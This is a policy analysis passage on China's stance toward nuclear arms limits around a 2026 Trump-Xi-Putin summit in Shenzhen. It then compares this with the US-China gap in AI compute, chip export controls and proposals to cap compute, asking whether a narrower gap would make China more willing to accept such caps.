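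If the report is right, this is the most interesting Chinese step of the period, because a government that treats secrecy as protection was suggesting that foreigners enter its weapons laboratories. But scientists from Chinese and American laboratories had already exchanged visits in the 1990s, when China had a far smaller arsenal. The Americans ended the programme amid accusations of Chinese spying. China therefore does not need a large arsenal to accept such visits. Visitors to a laboratory would also learn little about how many warheads China has in storage, which they would need to know to verify a limit.

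The same officials also had to deal with a dispute over nuclear testing. In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other countries, and in February 2026 his administration accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020. American officials say China used decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large empty cavern to weaken the seismic waves. That would help explain why monitors recorded only two very faint events.

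In the autumn of 2026 American scientists set off a 16-ton conventional explosion in a cavern in Nevada, the second in a series, to see what a muffled nuclear test would look like. This will help them detect such explosions in future, but it cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. The administration was also working on a way to verify that nobody was conducting small tests, and might show this method to the other four recognised nuclear powers.

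China has denied the accusation and responded with criticism of its own. Li told the UN committee that countries must honour their promises not to test, which sounded like a response to Trump's announcement. But Chinese officials also met Americans quietly during 2026 to discuss the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association. China had broken off formal talks two years earlier over a different grievance, so its willingness to discuss this one in private is a modest change. The meetings commit China to nothing, and they could benefit it if they helped to clear its name.

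### What the leaders agreed at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to talk about denuclearisation, while Beijing said the leaders would discuss "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations" (Hui Zhang, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, 2026). Zhang thought the leaders could not negotiate warhead numbers in a one-day meeting but could settle some principles and tell experts to start work.

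*China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official text of the leaders' joint statement published by Xinhua, has four points. Nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In two sentences on the subject, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no date or agenda, named no negotiators, and did not mention reductions or ceilings.

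Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he rightly pointed out that the wording of the 2022 five-power statement had gone further, since its signatories also declared their desire for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. He added that the five have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

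In the pledge, China accepted a separate nuclear forum with the United States and Russia, a format it had always refused. It had never refused to discuss nuclear risks, and had already done so with Washington alone and in the group of five. *Responsible Statecraft*, an American foreign policy magazine, considered the format the significant part of the pledge, according to a summary by the Lebanese site Lebanon24 (2026). In *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Associated Press reported that observers had doubted beforehand whether China would agree to nuclear talks at all (Tang, 2026).

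The second half of that subject could also take up much of the time. In October Li had accused an unnamed country, clearly Japan, of stockpiling plutonium and talking openly about acquiring nuclear weapons. If China wants a dialogue on proliferation to complain about Japan, and the United States wants one to talk about Iran, the three governments could meet for years without discussing the size of their own arsenals.

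### What Xi left out

In his own remarks, Xi made familiar points. He called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" hanging over humanity, said that countries should ban and destroy them completely, and urged respect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the usual Chinese demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. The long excerpt of the nuclear passage that the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) quoted from Chinese media does not include the demand either.

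Leaving out the demand could signal that Beijing is ready to be more flexible. It could just as easily be the courtesy of a host who wanted a friendly summit and had made the demand in Washington two months earlier. One news report from Shenzhen still described China as holding to it. The omission would be stronger evidence of flexibility if Chinese diplomats also stopped making the demand, especially in forums such as the UN, where they usually repeat it.

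Most of what Xi said was about politics. He listed four principles for relations among major powers, including respect for each other's political systems and no interference in internal affairs, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He also asked for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, though the joint statement created none. As one would expect from Zhao's account, Xi put political acceptance first and treated nuclear weapons as one part of the relationship.

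### Trump's 2,000 weapons

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese reply "okay, we'll [stop]", but then ask whether he will cut his own arsenal "by 2,000 weapons". He said this was hard for him to do, although "you only need about ten".

Taken literally, this would be the biggest change in China's position since 2019. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with a stockpile of 1,700, or 2.7 warheads for each of China's 620. That is a cut of a little over half, whereas Fu's condition in 2020 implied one of more than nine-tenths. China would stop well short of parity. The deal would resemble the one that George Perkovich's contact in Beijing suggested in 2019.

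The deal would be even better for Washington if the 2,000 warheads could come from its total inventory. Chinese negotiators would presumably notice that the United States already intends to dismantle 1,342 retired warheads and so would have to remove only 658 from its stockpile.

There is little reason to take the remark so literally. Only Trump has described the exchange, and he did not say who had asked the question, when, or whether it was a proposal or a retort. No Chinese official has confirmed it. Later that day, Trump told Reuters how hard it would be to give up half of 4,000 weapons, which is the same cut of 2,000, so the number may have been his own illustration. A Chinese official who asked "would you give up half of yours?" might have been making the usual point that the Americans should cut first. American diplomats could easily ask their Chinese counterparts whether the offer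 is real.

### Since the summit

None of the three governments has hurried to begin the dialogue. Right after the meeting, Putin acknowledged that the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, and Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at the working level, according to The Korea Times. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect talks "in the near future", let alone to discuss their format. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reported that he also wanted any security agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. Several days later the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had no three-way consultations planned, according to the Russian site Life.ru (2026). Russia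 could therefore delay the dialogue even if China wanted it.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, a sympathetic commentary, proposed judging the Shenzhen meeting partly by whether the two governments named negotiators in Miami. That is a fair test of whether they are serious about talking, but it would not show whether China will accept limits.

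ECFR suggests steps that would reveal more. China could join a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches and set up a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages, as the United States and Russia already have. More ambitiously, the three could promise to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the analysts who found the silos, thinks China is unlikely to exceed that limit even if it loads every launcher it has. The promise would therefore barely constrain Beijing and would give it equal status. If China still refused, the reason would probably not be fear of being held in an inferior position. It might not want to set a precedent, or it might expect to build many more launchers than outsiders think.

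### How the three forecasts did

All three forecasts predicted that China would refuse limits, because it was still far behind, its arsenal was growing, and Washington had met neither Wu's conditions nor Zhao's. China's seven years of refusals therefore cannot show which forecast is right.

The catch-up forecast has a strict and a gradual version. In the strict version, China's position doesn't change before parity. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* takes roughly this view. It predicts that China will stay out of negotiations until it has about 1,780 weapons, the number that the United States and Russia each keep ready, in around 2035. Beijing has never named that number, but the prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. In the gradual version, China should soften as the gap narrows. The American stockpile was 13 times the size of China's in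 2019 and is now six times the size. The only signs of softening on limits are Xi's omission of a sentence and a conversation that only Trump has described, which counts slightly against the gradual version.

The forecast that a larger arsenal makes China less willing to accept limits is hard to test because China already refused any negotiation on them in 2019. It could only add conditions, as Zhao says it has. The related argument that Beijing uses talks as a bargaining chip fits China's conduct better. Its supporters would have expected both the walkout over Taiwan and China's agreement to a vague dialogue while a $14 billion arms package for the island awaited Trump's signature.

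The view that politics matters more than numbers best fits China's conduct on risk reduction. China's stockpile rose every year, while its willingness to talk rose and fell with its relations with Washington. Between August 2025, when Guo rejected three-way talks, and November 2026, when Xi agreed to a three-way dialogue, China probably added only about 20 warheads, but its relations with Trump changed much more. Zhao's version of this view fits better than Wu's, because China became more willing to talk just as Golden Dome and the end of New START made its ability to retaliate less certain. Zhao would warn against seeing too much design in these changes, since he argues that widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy does (Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*).

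Changes in Trump's approach make it harder to tell whether a larger arsenal made China more willing to talk. He asked for three-way talks in both of his terms. Xi conceded nothing when China had about 300 warheads and agreed to a dialogue when it had 620. But in 2020 Trump wanted a treaty and was blaming China for the pandemic, whereas in 2026 he settled for a promise to talk and was meeting Xi every few months. Xi also had his own reasons to want calm, since Feng expects him to seek to extend his rule at a Communist Party congress in late 2027. Agreeing to a single sentence about nuclear dialogue was an easy way to please a president who was holding back weapons from Taiwan.

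The end of New START could also explain some of the change. While the treaty lasted, China could stay out of arms control and still benefit from the limit on deployed American warheads. Since February 2026 the United States has been free to load stored warheads onto its missiles, so Beijing has had more reason to keep Washington talking. If that is why Xi agreed to the dialogue, China's larger arsenal may have had little to do with it.

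## The AI compute gap and the proposals to cap compute

The United States has roughly six times as many nuclear warheads in its stockpile as China, and about seven times as much compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI systems). China has been narrowing the gap in warheads, but the gap in compute is probably widening.

### Why compute is the usual candidate for a cap

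A treaty that limited AI would have to limit something inspectors could count. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make well, whereas software and ideas are easy to copy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centres, and Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling.

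Chips are harder to track than missile silos because smugglers can move them. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each of which matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Customs records also conflict, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

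### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things, much as estimates of nuclear arsenals do.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones (Epoch AI) | just over 5% |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones (Epoch AI) | about 10% |
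| Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | about 14% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and describes the end of 2025. The second row, from October 2026, is the best one for comparing countries because the same records also include the American share, which was 72 per cent.

The last row is based on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 900,000 of these are Chinese-made, 460,000 are legal imports and 450,000 were smuggled. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. One of the author's colleagues worked backwards from the compute that Chinese AI models require and reached nearly the same total, but the author would still be shocked if the figure were accurate to much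 better than a factor of ten.

H100-equivalents also measure only how fast a chip calculates, not its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model.

The compute gap is widening, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The share of compute that Chinese companies own has fallen, and the computing power of new chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year. China therefore has to more than double its purchases and production every year just to keep its share.

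A rough calculation shows the gap widening in 2026. Suppose the United States had 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year, and China had 2 million. If the United States then received 70 per cent of Nvidia's expected output for the year, and China received only what its largest chip designer, Huawei, is expected to make, the United States would end the year with about 30 million and China with about 2.9 million. The ratio would rise from seven to one to more than ten to one. This calculation leaves out smuggling, smaller Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google designs for itself.

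Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, by contrast, assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. But it measures compute by the electricity that chips use, and Chinese companies need more electricity for each calculation. The 11 per cent comes from the Epoch AI database, in which China's share of computing power is just over 5 per cent. China's share of the electricity could therefore rise even as the country falls further behind in computing power.

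### What holds back Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Because each Ascend is slower, the gap in compute is much larger, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. The best Ascend available is about half as fast as an H100.

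One reason is that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, is a more immediate problem. The United States bars the three leading foreign makers from selling it to China, and no Chinese company could make it in volume by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory, which Epoch AI expects it to use up this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of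 Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate may be too high because it assumes that Chinese factories are already making enough memory for 240,000 of Huawei's better Ascend processors in 2026.

Huawei is more optimistic. In September it moved the launch of its next chip from late 2027 up to the first quarter, and it plans to link up to 100,000 chips in a cluster to make up for the weakness of each one, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the better type of Ascend chip in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so one customer could take much of the supply.

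### Export controls and the chips that Beijing turned away

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100 but no longer the company's best chip. The rule that followed in January 2026 capped shipments to China at half the quantity that went to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

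Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible in mid-July. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s under Chinese import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but she did not explain why.

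The chips in Hong Kong are worth about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that exporting three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That estimate may well be right, but Beijing turned down most of a much smaller number of chips. It apparently cares more about building its own chip industry than about closing the compute gap quickly.

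The United States has meanwhile restricted rented compute. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

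If Washington enforces the rule strictly, Chinese companies could lose much of the compute they rent, which ChinaTalk estimates at a million H100-equivalents, over a third of its total for China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The United States therefore already limits China's compute unilaterally, without accepting any limits itself.

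### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese compute

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the compute figures suggest. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind.

A country's total compute matters less for training one good model than for doing many things at once. A Chinese developer can concentrate its best chips on a single training run, learn from methods that American researchers publish, and train its model partly on the outputs of American models. Some Chinese developers may also have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting they were trained on these chips.

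The shortage may be more noticeable once a model is finished, because serving millions of customers takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and weaker demand could also explain the difference. Developers also need compute to run experiments, so the gap in models could widen later even if Chinese researchers are just as good. For now, China seems to have nearly caught up in model performance but to be falling further behind in chips, so negotiators could misjudge its position if they looked at only one of the two.

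### What a cap would do to the country behind

A compute cap could apply to a training run, a data centre or a whole country.

A cap on training runs limits the number of calculations that go into a single model. An H100 running for a month at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second performs roughly 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, so a thousand of them could reach a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> in that time. Both countries have far more chips than that, so under this cap the United States could no longer use its lead in compute to train a larger model than China. It could still run about seven times as many experiments and copies of the finished model. Reaching a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would take a million H100s a month. That cap would restrict the richest American companies first and might not restrict Chinese developers for years.

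A cap on data centres would also restrict the leader more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Under a ceiling of 100,000, Huawei could keep everything it has there but not grow to the expected 141,000 by 2028. The owner of Colossus 2 would have to remove more than nine-tenths of that site's compute. Companies could get around the ceiling by linking several smaller sites, which is why the new American rule counts linked data centres together.

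The closest equivalent to a ceiling on warheads is a cap on a country's total compute. Under a cap of 5 million H100-equivalents per country, the United States would have to switch off about 9 million of the 14 million in the earlier calculation, while China could add 3 million. A freeze would instead preserve the American lead of seven to one. If it took effect this year, it would keep China from falling further behind, whereas a nuclear freeze would keep China from catching up.

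National totals would be hard to define. Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents from an American company counts as Chinese, American or Malaysian. They would also need rules for replacing old chips with faster ones, or the ceiling would limit computing power less each year.

### The proposals so far

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitored those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it at a declared site open to monitoring.

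MIRI's draft treats China as an equal partner and sets the same ceilings for it as for the United States, with no extra allowance for being behind. The ceiling is very low. Going by its reported size and training data, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took roughly three times more computation than the ceiling allows. China would give up models that its companies already know how to build, but the United States would give up much more of what it could otherwise do.

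Calls to slow down became more common in 2026, including the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to take in outside evaluators first, then coordinate with each other on the pace of progress, and finally governments to cooperate. China matters mostly in that last step. Amodei has also argued for strict controls on selling chips to China, most directly in a January 2025 essay. A slowdown on those terms would leave China with less compute than its rivals while they coordinated, whereas MIRI's proposal would set equal ceilings.

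The US government supports none of these proposals. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but that superintelligence, his name for AI, needs watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Congress, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari called in late November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Washington has asked Beijing for nuclear limits since 2019, but Trump has shown no sign of asking for a cap on compute.

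### What China says about limits on AI

In its main official text on AI, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called on countries to build data centres and other computing infrastructure faster, and to help developing countries get access to them. It also wanted safety testing and common ways of grading risks, with a large role for the United Nations. The AI passages of its November 2025 white paper on arms control focused on military uses and on keeping weapons under human control. China did not propose a ceiling on compute in either text, or ask the country with the most chips to cut first, although it wants the countries with the most warheads to cut theirs first.

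Beijing has been blunter about American controls. After Washington published the rule on rented compute, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The ministry was objecting to limits that apply only to China, so its reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a cap that applied to both countries.

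### The dialogue agreed in September

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The two governments described the dialogue in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said it would take place in November.

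US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, said just before the summit season that work on the AI dialogue with China had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in control. Before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

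It is not clear whether officials held a separate session there or left the subject to the two presidents. Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

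If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House published the 2024 understanding, while the evidence for the new one is a television interview. Like the nuclear dialogue announced the same day, the new understanding aims to reduce risk and leaves both countries free to build as much as they can. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

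## Whether a narrower compute gap would make China readier to accept a cap

Since the AI dialogue sets no limits, China has not had to decide whether it would accept a compute cap. By analogy with the nuclear forecasts, China might refuse a cap while it is behind and bargain once the gap has narrowed. It might instead become less willing as it gains computing power, because it would have more to lose. Or its decision might depend less on the gap than on whether it feels secure and trusts Washington.

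The first forecast also applies readily to compute, because a freeze would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, much as a freeze on warheads would preserve one of six to one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib write in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it "permanently in second place".

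Chinese reactions to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown support them. The foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading alarm and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying *The Washington Post*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries were using their advantages in AI, and talk of national security, to deny others advanced technology. The *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

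The leading country can also refuse a cap. After the September summit, Trump said of AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years. A narrower gap might therefore change minds more in Washington than in Beijing, as the growth of the Soviet missile force did before 1972. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had already argued that China's recent advances made collaboration the rational American response.

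The National Institute for Public Policy expects a narrower compute gap to make China less willing to accept a cap. NIPP (2026) argued in July that China strongly prefers international limits on AI because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while the Americans obey. A trailing power can want limits, and one Soviet diplomat recalled that Moscow wanted them in 1969 because it was behind. But Beijing's reaction to Amodei two months after NIPP's paper did not suggest that it was eager for limits, at least on American terms.

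### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 20

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of compute, the follower has 20, and each can devote a quarter of its compute to its largest training run. The table shows what four caps would require of each country, and how the follower's position would change if it first grew to 60 units while the leader stayed at 100. All these numbers are invented.

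| Cap | Leader at 100 | Follower at 20 | Follower at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | keeps 100 | keeps 20 | keeps 60 |
| Equal national ceiling of 50 | removes 50 | may add 30 | removes 10 |
| Equal national ceiling of 20 | removes 80 | removes nothing | removes 40 |
| Training runs limited to 5 | cuts its largest run from 25 to 5 | keeps its largest run at 5 | cuts its largest run from 15 to 5 |

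At 20 units, the follower does worst under the freeze, which keeps it behind by five to one. An equal ceiling of 20 would let it keep all its chips and would remove the leader's advantage. The follower would give up the right to grow, but if it expected the leader to grow just as fast, it would still be better off with the ceiling than without it. It could therefore sensibly sign while the gap was at its widest. The leader would be more likely to refuse, because it would have to switch off four-fifths of its compute.

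The cap on training runs falls somewhere between these. It would stop the leader from training bigger models but let the follower go on training as before. The leader would still lose much less than under an equal national ceiling, because it could carry out 20 runs of the permitted size at once, compared with the follower's four, and would have five times as much compute for experiments and for serving customers.

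Once the follower has grown to 60 units, a freeze is less objectionable, because the leader's advantage is only 1.7 to one. The ceiling of 20 would now require a much larger sacrifice, because the follower would have to remove two-thirds of its compute. Catching up therefore makes a freeze easier for the follower to accept and a low equal ceiling harder. The first nuclear forecast fits the freeze, and the second fits the low ceiling.

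Nuclear negotiators could set an equal ceiling at whatever level China had reached. But advocates of a compute cap usually choose a ceiling below the level at which they think AI becomes dangerous, and they can't keep raising it to suit China without defeating its purpose. Chinese companies have already trained models above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If they train much larger ones, China will have more to give up by signing, even though the treaty would treat it as an equal.

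### Whether there is such a thing as enough compute

The third nuclear forecast assumes that more warheads add little once a government is sure it can retaliate. There is no obvious point past which more chips add little. A country with more chips can serve more customers and run more experiments, and if AI systems take over research, it can run more of those systems. A Chinese leader who was content with 900 warheads might still want as many chips as the United States has.

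People disagree about how dangerous it is to be behind in AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whichever country first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will win. An essay in Lawfare, an American law and security journal, argues that the competition has no point at which one country wins, and that a temporary lead brings only small rewards, because new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them and software is easier to copy.

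If the first view is right, China could not safely accept a freeze at any ratio, and the United States could not safely accept equality. If the second is right, either country could live with a somewhat unequal cap, though it would have less reason to want one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effect of such advanced systems on international relations is very hard to predict. Given that uncertainty, a cautious government might refuse any cap it could not easily leave.

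Sabotage may be the closest equivalent in AI to secure nuclear retaliation. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state could deter its rival from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable the rival's projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A country might be able to do this with far less compute than its rival. If Chinese leaders trusted their own threat to work, they might tolerate a wide compute gap, as China has tolerated a wide gap in warheads. But specialists dispute whether the threat would work, partly because a government would have to detect a dangerous project in time. Nuclear weapons also give China some protection against a rival with better AI, unless AI helps the United States find Chinese missiles, as some Chinese researchers fear.

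Chinese leaders may also want AI for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who found that prestige helped drive the American and Soviet space race and suggested that it might do the same in AI. An equal cap would recognise China's status, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted to be seen to win.

### Chips earn money and soon become obsolete

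Warheads cost money to build and maintain but earn none, so one reason to limit them is to save money. That probably mattered to Moscow in 1972. Companies earn money from chips by renting them out or using them to sell services, so a national cap would cost both countries revenue. As Chinese AI companies earned more, they would have more reason to lobby against a cap, and their government would have more tax revenue and jobs to lose. This is the best reason to expect that a narrower gap would make China less willing to accept a cap.

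A cap on training runs would avoid most of this problem, because companies could still use as many chips as they liked to run finished models. It might suit Beijing fairly well. Kyle Chan, an American specialist on Chinese technology, writes that Chinese policymakers are concentrating on securing supplies and spreading the use of AI throughout the economy (Chan, in *China is scared of AI*). Neither aim requires the largest possible training run. Chinese developers who want to match the best American models would still object.

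Chips also lose their value much faster than warheads. If sales of new computing power kept growing 2.5-fold each year, each year's new chips would make up about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, and the latest two years' chips would make up 84 per cent. Today's gap would soon matter little compared with the gap in new purchases.

The follower in the example could therefore catch up very quickly if it could buy enough chips. Suppose the leader's 100 units grew 2.5-fold each year, to 250 and then 625. If the follower bought as many new chips as the leader in both years, it would grow from 20 units to 545, raising its share of the leader's total from a fifth to almost nine-tenths. If it bought none, its share would fall to about 3 per cent. By contrast, China would need decades to match the American nuclear stockpile, even at its fastest recent pace.

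A long freeze on compute would therefore be strange. A country that kept the chips it had would soon own obsolete machines, but one allowed to replace them would keep gaining computing power unless the treaty limited total computing power instead of the number of chips. Rapid ageing would help negotiators in one way, because the country with more compute could get down to a lower ceiling mostly by not replacing old chips, without destroying expensive ones that still worked well.

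### Trading export controls for a cap

The United States has some control over how many chips China can get, unlike how many warheads it can build. Early in 2026, Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quoted an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced that year as China. The range depends on which kind of calculation one uses to compare chips.

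These controls affect the value of any equal ceiling. In the table, a ceiling of 50 allows the follower to add 30 units, but if the leader will not sell it chips or the machines to make them, the ceiling would work like a freeze. Washington could offer to let China buy chips up to the ceiling in return for a promise not to exceed it. China would get chips it wanted, and the United States would get a limit that export controls alone could not maintain for long if China learned to make good chips.

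*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this type, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs.) In the model, when the prize for leadership is large, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Under the catch-up forecast, by contrast, agreement should become more likely until the gap closes completely.

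Beijing has let in so few H200s that it is uncertain whether it would concede much to get American chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*), so they evidently wanted the chips more than the government did. Chinese chipmakers would lose out if foreign chips became plentiful, and Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would sell it chips for a few years and then stop.

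Chipmaking machines would probably tempt Beijing more. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025. These systems, which print the circuits on chips, are especially hard for Chinese companies to copy. If imports continued at that rate, China could nearly or fully match the United States in making AI chips within a decade. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines.

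Nick Brown, who studied these exports for the Center for Technology and Statecraft, wants to cut them off so that the United States keeps its advantage into the 2030s and has more time to deal with powerful AI. His policy would also give Washington something more valuable to offer in negotiations. But if American politicians came to believe that safety depended on the lead itself, they would be reluctant to give it up for a treaty.

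Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. That might work better than offering chips, but it would also confirm what Chinese officials suspect. The Cairo Review traces the present export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, and to the gradual choice of China as the main target. A Chinese official who heard an American propose a compute cap might well see it as another form of the same policy.

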